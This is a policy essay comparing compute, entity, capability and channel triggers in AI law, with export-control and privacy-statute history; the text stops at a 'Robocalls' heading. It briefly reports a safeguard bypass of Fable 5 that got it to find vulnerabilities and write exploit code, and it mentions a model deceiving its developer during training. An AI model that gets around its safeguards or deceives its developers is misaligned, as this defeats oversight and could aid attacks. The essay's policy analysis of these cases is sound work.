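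*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analyzes OpenAI's measurements of 13 models on one fixed collection of the company's own code. The models' loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

Loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, and a loss curve does not separate this effect from that of better training methods, so the curve does not show that methods are improving seven times as fast. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of research at once and used computing power it had not been able to exploit before. If so, part of the jump was a one-time catch-up.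 Any increase in compute moved OpenAI's new models toward or over the legal threshold, as the drafters intended, but any gains from better methods made the models more capable without changing their legal status.

Anthropic's disclosures bear more directly on where the threshold should be. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's. It also indicates that Anthropic's frontier models have mostly used no more than 10^26 operations, as *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out on LessWrong. The post added that Anthropic had since clarified that this includes training after pretraining. A reply to the post notes that the statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, not all of them, so the largest may well have used more than 10^26.

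Most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that Anthropic says pushed the frontier of capabilities, therefore seem to fall outside the definition of a frontier model in California, New York and Illinois. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained one larger model, but duties that apply model by model would not cover the others. This is the best evidence so far that the threshold is already under-inclusive. It also makes Epoch AI's projection of about 30 models above the threshold by the start of 2027 look less certain, although other developers may use more compute than Anthropic.

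Lawmakers could in principle use pretraining loss as the trigger instead of compute. Loss falls with better methods as well as with more compute, so a loss threshold would not need regular correction for algorithmic efficiency. But Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Lorica also reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. A legal test would also need a standard text on which to measure every company's models, whereas OpenAI measured loss on private code.

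### Export limits on computers and encryption

US export law has used numbers of this kind for much longer. In the 1990s and 2000s, American companies needed a license to sell a computer to certain countries if its speed exceeded a set number of MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The government wanted to stop countries such as China and Russia from getting machines that could help design nuclear weapons and other military systems, without blocking ordinary trade. Unlike today's thresholds, MTOPS measured speed, but it too used raw calculation as a proxy for something harder to measure. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, wrote in its 1998 report *Export Controls* that a higher MTOPS figure in principle meant greater raw performance but did not give a machine's actual performance on a given application.

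The government sorted countries into four tiers. It required no license for sales to Western Europe and Japan, and essentially banned sales to countries such as Iran and Iraq. The limits for the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Israel, caused the most argument.

| Date | License needed for third-tier countries |
|---|---|
| Before January 1996 | above 1,500 MTOPS for most exports, before the tiers existed |
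| January 1996 | above 7,000 for civilian buyers, and from 2,000 for military ones |
| August 2000 | above 28,000 for all buyers |
| By January 2001 | above 85,000 |
| January 2002 | above 190,000 |

Most of these figures come from GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) and *Export Controls* (2002). The Register (2001) reported the increase to 85,000, which President Clinton announced before leaving office. He had also announced changes in July 1999 and February 2000. By GAO's count, presidents revised the limits seven times between 1993 and January 2002 and raised them nearly a thousandfold, or about 2.4-fold a year. Most of the changes came in the last two years of that period.

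Presidents raised the limits mainly because ordinary machines kept getting faster. A limit that had once covered only rare supercomputers began to cover business servers, which foreign companies could also sell. Raising the number dealt with this over-inclusion reasonably well, and Epoch AI projects the same problem for the 10^26 threshold.

Raising the limit could not deal with clusters, which are groups of ordinary computers linked to work on one problem. By 1999, people had used readily available parts to build clusters that reached up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit for a single machine that the President set in August 2000. The parts needed no license because each computer was below the limit. One cluster was at a research center in India, a third-tier country. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, warned in an analysis that ignoring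 clusters led to "a false sense of security." Lowering the limit would not have helped either, because a limit low enough to cover the parts would also have covered ordinary office computers around the world.

The limit still had some value despite clusters. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that a cluster was harder to operate than to build, because without a vendor's software people had to do much of the scheduling and data handling by hand. In 2001 a Defense Department analysis concluded that clusters were not comparable to a single fast computer. The State Department disagreed, arguing that the government could no longer control high-performance computing at all. In 2002 GAO thought that raising the limit would give some countries machines they had found difficult to build.

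The official reasons for raising the limit were often thin. A 1998 statute required the President to tell Congress whether other countries could supply computers with performance between the old and new limits, what military uses such computers had, and how those uses would affect national security. The increase to 190,000 began with a letter from an industry coalition. Industry representatives told officials that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would flood the market in early 2002. The President's report named 10 companies as producers, but when GAO contacted them, only one was making such a server. The Commerce Department had not done its own study of foreign supply because, officials said, industry had made its case informally. Computer sellers knew the market best and had a direct interest in a higher limit, while no company had a comparable interest in arguing for a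 lower one.

The government took longer to change the unit than to change the number. GAO reported in December 2000 that government computer experts and industry representatives agreed that MTOPS was out of date, partly because it handled new processor designs badly. A Commerce Department advisory committee had examined three alternatives, but none solved the problem of clusters. The government kept MTOPS and raised the limit twice more. By June 2006, it had switched to "weighted teraflops" (trillions of floating-point operations per second, weighted by processor type), according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). GAO found that the President's justification for the new limit still did not fully meet the requirements of the 1998 statute.

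The computer limits had a mixed record on the tests for a lasting trigger. Exporters could tell whether a machine needed a license, and presidents could update the number without a new statute. But the limits gradually became less effective at restricting foreign militaries' access to computing power, which was the government's concern.

Encryption export rules had a similar weakness. In the early 1990s American companies could readily export mass-market software only if its encryption keys were no longer than about 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. In 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used about 250 workstations to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. By then the government had begun to allow some exports with 56-bit keys, which have 65,536 times as many possible values. The following year the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights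 group, built a machine that found a 56-bit key in less than three days. The rules left foreign customers with weak American products while foreign companies were free to sell stronger ones. In January 2000 the government largely stopped relying on key length and gave more weight to the type of product and the buyer. Companies could export retail products with keys of any length after a technical review, and stricter conditions applied to other products sold to foreign governments.

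### Who can move the line

A president could revise the computer limits by executive action. Current AI laws and bills differ on who can change the threshold and whether they can raise it, lower it, or both.

| Text | Who can change the line | Direction | Can an official add a single model below the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission, by delegated act | up or down | yes, by designation |
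| California SB 53 | Legislature, after a yearly review | up or down | no |
| FRONTIER Act (House bill) | Under Secretary of Commerce, by regulation | up only | no such power in its provision on thresholds |

The European power is the broadest. Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission amend the thresholds by delegated act, a regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. Maldonado points out that the article expressly mentions improvements in algorithms and hardware. The Commission can also supplement the count of operations with benchmarks and other indicators. Once it has evidence about a particular distilled model far below 10^25 operations, it can cover that model by designating it, without lowering the threshold for everyone else.

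In California, the Department of Technology must review the definition of a frontier model every year and recommend changes to the legislature, starting by January 1, 2027. It can recommend widening or narrowing the definition, but its recommendations have no legal effect until the legislature passes a bill and the governor signs it. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year, it will fall to a ninth during a two-year delay.

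The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill introduced by Representative Jay Obernolte, would create a federal regulator, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill starts with the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations. The regulator "may by regulation increase" that figure, along with the revenue and spending figures that determine which companies have the heavier duties. The regulator must review the figures at least every two years and publish a decision on "whether an increase is warranted." A change takes effect no sooner than 180 days after the regulator publishes the final rule.

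The bill lets the regulator raise a compute threshold but not lower it, which does not fit the criteria the regulator must apply. It must set each threshold at the level that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leaves out those that do not. It must also consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are normally a reason to lower a compute threshold. Suppose that the bill passes, and that two years later models trained with 2 × 10^25 operations can do what once took more than 10^26. If the regulator finds that these models present catastrophic risk, the threshold will be five times too high, and only Congress will be able to lower it.

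A power only to raise the threshold can therefore help when the rule covers too many models, for example because many old-fashioned models now exceed the threshold, but not when better methods or distillation produce dangerous models below it. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the second problem may already be the more pressing one at 10^26.

The restriction may also discourage the regulator from making justified increases, because the bill does not expressly allow it to reverse them. If the regulator raised the threshold to 10^27 and a new training method then made models at 3 × 10^26 dangerous, it might be unable to bring those models back under the law. A cautious regulator might therefore leave the threshold alone, even as more harmless models exceed it.

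There are reasons to let an agency raise the line but not lower it. An agency that could lower it could regulate companies that Congress chose to leave alone, and developers may plan large investments around the present number. The history of the computer limits also suggests that most pressure will be for increases. But lowering the line would threaten small companies less than it might seem, because the bill's heavier duties also depend on revenue and spending. A startup with little of either would escape those duties even if the compute line fell to 10^25. Congress could also allow reductions under stricter conditions than increases, such as published evidence of a specific danger and a longer notice period.

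A regulator with the power to lower the threshold as well as raise it could use that power against distillation, but only by also covering many models that pose no comparable danger. Catching the student model in the earlier example would require a threshold below 3 × 10^24 operations. Lowering the threshold would not address inference compute at all, because a training threshold doesn't count the operations a model performs after training.

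## Rules that attach to a company's size or a model's tested abilities

Critics of compute thresholds have proposed replacing them with entity triggers, which are based on a company's revenue or spending, or with direct tests of what a model can do. Entity triggers appear in several American laws and bills, usually alongside a compute threshold. Tests of ability appear in the EU AI Act and in an American executive order of June 2026. Ten days after that order, the US government imposed export controls on two AI models because of what one of them could reportedly be made to do.

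### The case for regulating the developer

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that a frontier AI law should apply to large developers and cover all their risky activities. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, published the paper, which Ball co-wrote before joining the White House science office.

Their main reason is that much of the danger lies outside any single model. A foreign government might steal a company's poorly guarded secret training method and use it to build powerful models of its own. A poorly vetted employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. A developer might also run hundreds of small models together on one task, and the group could be as dangerous as one large model even though each is far below a compute threshold. Or a developer might have a very capable model with no knowledge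 of how to make biological weapons and a weak model with that knowledge. A rule applied to each model separately could miss the risk of using them together.

A law about models also has to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune old models, combine them and connect them to other software. Requiring a safety report for every small change would make the law unworkable, but a definition that covered fewer changes might leave out an important one. Under an entity trigger, a company could report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found, and report major decisions in between, without anyone having to decide whether a changed model counts as new.

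Ball and Ramakrishnan draw a parallel with finance and insurance. American law regulates many financial institutions as companies, with requirements that vary by size, because their products change quickly and a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. It regulates medicines one product at a time, because drug development is slow and changes little from year to year, and the manufacturer's conduct rarely makes a pill more dangerous after it ships. The banking parallel suits a model that runs on its developer's own computers, where the developer has to keep watching for new attacks. A downloadable model is more like a pill, because the developer cannot monitor or repair the copies, although other people can modify them.

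Most of these arguments concern the duties a law imposes rather than what triggers them. A law could cover any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and impose duties on the whole company. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that this would bring many of the same benefits as an entity trigger. But an entity trigger should be more durable, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than their models do, and legislators can follow spending more easily than training methods. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois don't test this prediction, because they all still use a compute threshold.

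### Three ways to measure size

California's SB 53 adds a revenue test to its compute threshold. As the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* explains, every frontier developer must publish a report before releasing a model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and disclose their assessments of catastrophic risk.

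Michigan's HB 4668, which is still at an early stage, sets its threshold by spending rather than compute. It covers a developer that spent $100 million on models in the past year and at least $5 million on any one of them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by CSIS, another Washington think tank, suggests that the drafters had DeepSeek's R1 in mind. R1 reportedly cost only about $6 million, but hundreds of experiments preceded its final training run, and the $100 million test might capture their cost.

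The federal FRONTIER Act would cover a developer only if it has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and passes both a revenue test and a spending test. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Trahan's office, "large" developers would have to publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly independent audit and register with the government. "Very large" developers would also have to hire a licensed outside organization to continuously assess whether they were controlling catastrophic risk well enough.

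| Text | Compute line | Money test | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, heavier duties | 10^26 | revenue above $500 million | previous calendar year |
| Michigan HB 4668 | none | $100 million on models, with $5 million on one | previous 12 months |
| FRONTIER Act, large | 10^26 | revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | previous 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, very large | 10^26 | revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | previous 36 months |
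| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause | none | more than $1 billion in spending on general-purpose AI research | previous calendar year, or planned for this one |

Because the FRONTIER Act's lower spending test counts $1 billion over 36 months, a company can meet it by spending an average of about $333 million a year, roughly a third of the yearly rate in the sample clause.

Larch, an invented developer, had revenue of $40 million, $90 million and $300 million over the past three years. It spent $150 million, $450 million and $900 million on AI development in those years, and it plans to spend $1.4 billion this year. Its largest model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train.

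Larch is a frontier developer under SB 53, but it has only the lighter duties because its revenue last year was $300 million. Michigan's bill would easily cover it. Under the FRONTIER Act, its 36-month totals of $430 million in revenue and $1.5 billion in spending make it a large developer, but far from a very large one.

| | SB 53, heavier duties | Michigan HB 4668 | FRONTIER Act, large | Sample clause |
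|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larch as described | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Its largest model took only 6 × 10^25 operations | no | yes | no | yes |
| It has not sold anything yet | no | yes | no | yes |
| Its revenue last year was $600 million | yes | yes | yes | yes |

In the second row, Larch is no longer a frontier developer, so it loses even the lighter duties under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. Both texts combine a compute trigger with an entity test. They protect small companies from heavy duties, but they cannot reach a rich company whose dangerous models take little compute to train. Using Epoch AI's estimates from May 2026, CSIS found that only xAI and OpenAI met SB 53's compute test. Both also met its revenue test, so on CSIS's count the revenue test had not yet excluded anyone. Epoch AI's 2025 report had also put a model from Anthropic above the compute line.

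The third row shows a weakness of revenue as a measure. A laboratory with wealthy investors could train one of the world's most capable models before it had any customers. Spending is a better guide to what a company is building, although revenue better reflects whether it can afford to comply.

Spending is harder to define, however. The U.S. House of Representatives bill counts money attributable to AI "development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation", regardless of how the company treats it in its accounts. Suppose Larch had bought a $1.6 billion cluster and used half of it for training and half for answering customers' questions. Counting only the training half would add $800 million to Larch's total, while counting the whole cluster would be enough to put Larch over the $1 billion line. A spending test without a compute threshold must also define the kind of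 AI it covers, or it will include a carmaker that spends billions on self-driving software. The sample clause avoids this by counting only research on models meant for a wide range of intellectual tasks.

A developer might try to avoid an entity trigger by dividing its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already treat related companies as one in bankruptcy, labor and banking law, and that the scheme would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier. The FRONTIER Act adds affiliates' revenue and spending to the developer's own. Companies can generally foresee when an entity trigger will apply, because their finance departments can usually tell many months ahead that revenue or spending is nearing the threshold.

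### Dangerous models from small companies

The most serious objection to entity triggers is that a small company can build a dangerous model. Governor Newsom made a version of this argument in September 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, which covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. In his veto message, quoted by CSIS, he warned that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, and that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous".

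Newsom was criticizing a test of the model's size, but his argument applies more strongly to a test of the company's size. A twelve-person firm could fine-tune a biology model for a few hundred thousand dollars. It could also download a large developer's open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy, and train away its safeguards. None of the money tests in the table would cover that firm. They might cover the original developer, but that developer doesn't control the firm's copy.

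Newsom signed SB 53 a year later. An earlier version of the bill had tried to meet his objection. It would have required the state's attorney general to send the legislature a proposal for dealing with poorly funded developers, or developers well behind the frontier, if he determined that they might create substantial catastrophic risk. He could not have extended the law to those developers himself. The legislature removed this provision but kept the finding about smaller companies that it attached to the law.

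Ball and Ramakrishnan concede much of the objection. If models well behind the frontier could help many people build biological weapons, regulating large developers might not be enough. They admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. Strict limits on who could possess or use such models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close cooperation among countries. They favor investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, partly with the help of the most advanced models. But they think rules for large developers would still be necessary, because some dangers, such as a model that skillfully deceives its developer during training, would probably appear at the frontier first.

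Those rules could also give governments early warning. Suppose that a large developer discovers a dangerous new ability in a model that cost $200 million to train, and that the compute needed to reproduce the ability falls by two-thirds each year. If the price of compute stays the same, another developer could reproduce it for about $22 million after two years and for less than $5 million after three and a half. A law that made the large developer disclose its discovery would give governments that time to prepare for small developers to reach the same ability. Distillation could shorten the period considerably, and publishing the model's weights would end it at once. The reply is therefore fairly strong for abilities that spread slowly from closed models, but weak for abilities of open-weight models.

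### How a test of ability could trigger a duty

Meeting Newsom's objection seems to require a trigger based on what a model can do, regardless of who built it or how little it cost. The EU AI Act comes closest, because its 10^25 threshold only creates a presumption that a model has "high-impact capabilities", which is the underlying test. Under the Act, evaluators should establish this with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks.

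The Commission can use its power to designate smaller models on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. An annex to the Act, Annex XIII, lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the compute used in training
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomously the model can work, how well it learns new tasks and what tools it can use
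- the model's reach in the European market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end users

Only one item in the annex concerns the model's tested abilities. The last two count users, which is closer to an affected-party trigger because these counts indicate how many people a failure might affect. Because the Commission can designate a model for its impact as well as its capabilities, popularity can count in favor of designation. This flexibility lets the Commission respond to an unexpected model, but it also makes designation hard to predict, because the annex does not specify how much weight each item should have.

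A pure capability trigger would need to be more exact. It might read, "A developer must notify the government if its model takes over a standard simulated company network in at least half of trials." To apply that rule, someone would have to decide which tools and how much computing power the model may use, how many attempts make up one trial, and who runs the test.

Such details can decide the result. If a model has a 2 percent chance of breaking in on each attempt, and each trial allows one attempt, it will fail the test badly. If each trial allows 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

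1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87,

so it will pass easily. The right number of attempts depends on how attackers would behave. A criminal who can try quietly all night needs only one success, while one whose first failure sets off an alarm needs a more reliable model. Inference compute and tools matter too, since, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, a model's abilities depend partly on the software that developers combine it with. A low score may therefore mean only that the testers made little effort, and a model that failed before release might pass a year later, when users have built better tools around it.

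Tests also become saturated, with most new models scoring near the maximum. Suppose a test has 100 tasks and a pass mark of 60. At first only one new model in ten passes, but three years later every new model scores above 95. If the law concerns a fixed danger, it is right to cover them all, but the test no longer helps a regulator decide which to examine first. Saturation is worse for a relative definition such as Europe's. If the most advanced model scores 98 and an older one scores 96, the regulator can't tell whether the two are equally capable or whether harder tasks would separate them. The regulator then needs a new test, and companies have to find out again which of their models the rule covers.

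Tests of a model's abilities can also come too late. By the time testing of a finished model is complete, someone may have stolen it or the developer may have started using it internally. Developers can test unfinished versions, but Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that abilities are hardest to determine while training is still changing them. Rules on protecting a model from theft therefore need an earlier trigger, such as compute or spending.

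Ball and Ramakrishnan's strongest argument is that capability triggers give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one brings new duties. Governments still depend on developers for much of what they know about these abilities. A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring a minimum amount of testing or by running the tests itself, but it would again need a simpler trigger to decide whose models to test. In a note, Ball and Ramakrishnan allow that a capability trigger might be reasonable for a model that "clearly exhibits certain highly dangerous capabilities", if lawmakers drafted it cautiously.

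### Mythos and the June executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos model to a restricted group of users. It could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems without human help. According to CSIS, this led the Trump administration, which had opposed most AI regulation, to consider reviewing the most capable models before release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to do.

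The result was the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2. It told agencies to develop, within 60 days, a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have reached that level. The definition doesn't depend on training compute or the developer's size, so the trigger is based almost entirely on capability.

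The steps that follow designation are voluntary. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. The order states that this part does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days of access and that some in the industry wanted 14.

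Keeping the test secret makes it harder for developers to train their models to the test, but it also prevents them from working out in advance whether a model will be covered. The order therefore lets them ask the government about models still under development. The government finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that it would not disclose the contents. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the government had still not published them by September 10. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside experts to catch errors. It recommends adding federally funded research centers as independent assessors.

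### The export-control directive

The government first acted on a particular model before any of this was in place. On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners that used it for cyber defense. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls on both.

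The government did not publish the letter, but News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes its main sentence, which required Anthropic to get a license before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". It also covered "deemed" exports, which include giving a foreigner access inside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirms that the restriction applied to the company's own foreign employees.

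The directive did not forbid Americans to use the two models, but Anthropic shut them off for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A rule triggered by users' nationality was therefore, in practice, a ban on both models.

The government was reacting to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the method got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In Anthropic's own tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but the government has not published evidence against it. If Anthropic is right, the directive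 was poorly targeted, because it either left alone many other models with the same dangerous ability or shut down two models for little benefit. However, the government may have feared that similar methods would unlock the stronger abilities that Fable 5 shared with Mythos 5.

The legal basis was also uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter: a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog notes that the regulation concerns users from certain countries, including Russia and China, whereas the directive covered foreigners from every country. The Commerce Department had also advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote access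 to software was not an export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says private letters like this are fairly common for sales of chip-making equipment to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of the department's export bureau later told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

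The controls ended in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, and Anthropic's foreign employees, from the license requirement for Mythos 5. On June 30 he wrote that a license was "no longer required" for either model, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that the second letter relied on Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, to work with the government on how it releases models, and to disclose malicious use. The department reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that, by its account, blocked the reported method more than 99 percent of the time but also refused more harmless coding requests.

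No court ruled on the directive. One customer with employees in Canada sued but dropped the case after access returned, as its lawyers note in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

The episode shows that a government can act on a model's demonstrated abilities within days, without waiting to learn how much compute its training took. But such action can be very hard for developers to foresee. The letter named two models and set no general standard, so another developer could not have learned from it which abilities, or which failures of safeguards, would bring the same treatment. Anthropic argued that treating every narrow bypass this way would essentially halt new releases by all the leading developers.

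Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale for such cases with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. The first criterion would have decided the June case, since on Anthropic's evidence the Amazon method would have scored close to zero on it. The scale is voluntary, and the companies it would apply to are helping to write it.

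The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July, would write emergency action into law. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a frontier model after finding in writing that it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk." A provisional order would need only a preliminary finding and would expire after 45 days. A final order would expire after 90 days, but the Secretary could renew it on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order, and could then go to court. The bill would make this the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on such grounds. But the bill's compute threshold applies here too, so if a dangerous model took fewer than 10^26 operations, the Secretary could not use the new power and the developer would not be protected against another letter like the one in June.

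## Rules tied to a type of product, business or release

A channel trigger depends on something a company already knows, such as whether it rents out videos, insures patients or sells software to the public. It is easy to apply at first because no one has to count operations or test a model. Problems arise when people get the same service, or suffer the same harm, through a kind of business that the drafters had never seen.

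The words may then keep their old meaning, so that the law doesn't cover the new business until a legislature acts. This leaves people unprotected, but companies know the law doesn't apply to them. Courts and agencies may instead stretch the words to cover the new business. That keeps people protected, but a company may learn only from a lawsuit that the law applies to it.

Four federal privacy statutes show both outcomes.

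| Statute | Words that set its scope | What the drafters had in mind | What came later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored Communications Act (1986) | "electronic communication service" and "remote computing service" | dial-up email, and firms that processed other companies' data | email archives in the cloud |
| Video Privacy Protection Act (1988) | "video tape service provider" | video rental stores | streaming, and websites with video clips |
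| Telephone Consumer Protection Act (1991) | "automatic telephone dialing system" and "artificial or prerecorded voice" | machines that dialed random numbers and played tapes | calls to stored customer lists, and AI voices |
| HIPAA (1996) | health plans, clearinghouses, and providers that bill electronically | insurers and doctors moving away from paper claims | health apps and chatbots |

### Stored email

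The Stored Communications Act limits when a provider may disclose its customers' messages and when police may demand them. It divides providers by the service they offer. An electronic communication service lets people send or receive messages. A remote computing service offers the public "computer storage or processing services", which in 1986 often meant running other companies' payroll on the provider's mainframe.

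People then dialed in to collect their email, and the provider usually deleted its copy, so a message still on the provider's computer six months later looked abandoned. Congress therefore required a search warrant for messages that a communication service had stored for 180 days or less, but let police get older ones with a subpoena or court order, neither of which requires probable cause.

In 2004 Google launched Gmail with a gigabyte of free storage and encouraged people to keep everything. The 180-day rule still applied, but it now gave the weakest protection to archives covering years of a person's life. Courts also disagreed about which messages were in "electronic storage", a term that includes copies kept for backup. The Ninth Circuit held in *Theofel v. Farey-Jones* (2004) that an email the user had read and left on the server was a backup. South Carolina's highest court rejected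 a similar claim in *Jennings v. Jennings* (2012). According to the lead opinion, the server's copy was not a backup because the user had no other copy.

The decisive ruling, *United States v. Warshak* (2010), rested on the Constitution rather than the Act. Prosecutors investigating Steven Warshak, who sold herbal supplements, had obtained about 27,000 of his emails from his internet provider without a warrant. The Sixth Circuit held that this violated the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, and that the Act was unconstitutional to the extent that it allowed such searches. The court still allowed the evidence because the agents had relied on the Act in good faith. The ruling was binding in only four states, but large providers began to insist on warrants everywhere. In 2016 the House voted 419 to 0 to add a warrant requirement to the Act, but the Senate did not pass the bill.

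So the Act's trigger, which was based on the channel, failed, and a constitutional right that applies to any type of service provided the protection instead. AI safety rules have no similar fallback, because nothing in the Constitution requires a private developer to test its models.

Chatbots don't fit the old categories well. A conversation with a chatbot involves no second person, so the service looks more like remote computing than email. But the Act's rules on police access to remote computing cover customers' data only if the provider is allowed to access the contents solely for storage and processing. A company that reserves the right to train new models on its users' conversations may fall outside those rules.

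### Video rentals and streaming

In 1987 a Washington newspaper published a list of films that the family of Robert Bork, then a Supreme Court nominee, had rented. Congress responded with the Video Privacy Protection Act (VPPA), which bars a "video tape service provider" from disclosing what its customers watch.

The statute continued to apply after videotapes fell out of use because its definition covers any business that rents, sells or delivers "prerecorded video cassette tapes or similar audio visual materials". When viewers sued the streaming service Hulu, a federal court in California held in 2012 that streamed video was similar enough, since Congress had meant to protect the privacy of people's viewing, whatever the format. Without the words "or similar audio visual materials", Hulu would have had a strong argument that the Act did not apply to it. Congress soon relied on the same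 reading when it amended the Act. Netflix wanted its customers to be able to share their viewing history on Facebook, and the amendment, which took effect in 2013, let them consent online for up to two years at a time.

The current dispute is over who counts as a "consumer", which the Act defines as a "renter, purchaser, or subscriber of goods or services" from such a provider. Balls & Strikes' *The Supreme Court's Right Flank Wants to Give You Fewer Privacy Rights* (2026) describes the case before the Supreme Court. Michael Salazar signed up for the newsletter of 247Sports.com, a college sports site that Paramount owned, and watched videos there. The site contained a Facebook tracking pixel, code that reports visitors' activity to Facebook. The company delivers videos, but Salazar had subscribed to its newsletter.

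The Second Circuit, in *Salazar v. National Basketball Association*, and the Seventh Circuit held that a subscription to any of the provider's goods or services makes someone a consumer under the Act. The Sixth Circuit, in the Paramount case, and the D.C. Circuit require a subscription to audiovisual material. A publishers' group urged the Supreme Court to adopt the narrower reading, according to MediaPost's *Alliance Calls For Narrow Definition Of Consumer In Paramount Video Case* (2026). The Act allows damages of $2,500 per person. If a site's pixel reported a million newsletter subscribers who watched its free clips, the site could owe $2.5 billion under the broader reading and nothing under the narrower one.

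Paramount argued that the broad reading would turn the Act into an "unworkable internet-privacy regime", according to Law360's *Paramount Urges High Court To Limit Video Privacy Lawsuits*. The Court heard the case on October 14, 2026. Law360's *Justices Appear Wary Of Broad Reach For Video Privacy Law* described several justices as hesitant about a broad reading, but Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Is Leaning Toward a Digital Privacy Victory*, thought the oral argument favored Salazar.

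Whether someone is a "consumer" under this Act depends on their dealings with one type of business, although the word sounds like a trigger based on who is affected. The word became far more important than it had been in 1988 when that type of business expanded from rental stores to nearly every website with video clips. Courts have also begun to narrow other parts of the Act. In *Solomon v. Flipps Media* (2025), the Second Circuit held that a disclosure counts only if an ordinary person could use it to identify what somebody watched. The strings of code that a pixel sends generally do not meet that test, so a newsletter subscriber in New York may be a "consumer" and still lose the case.

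### Robocalls

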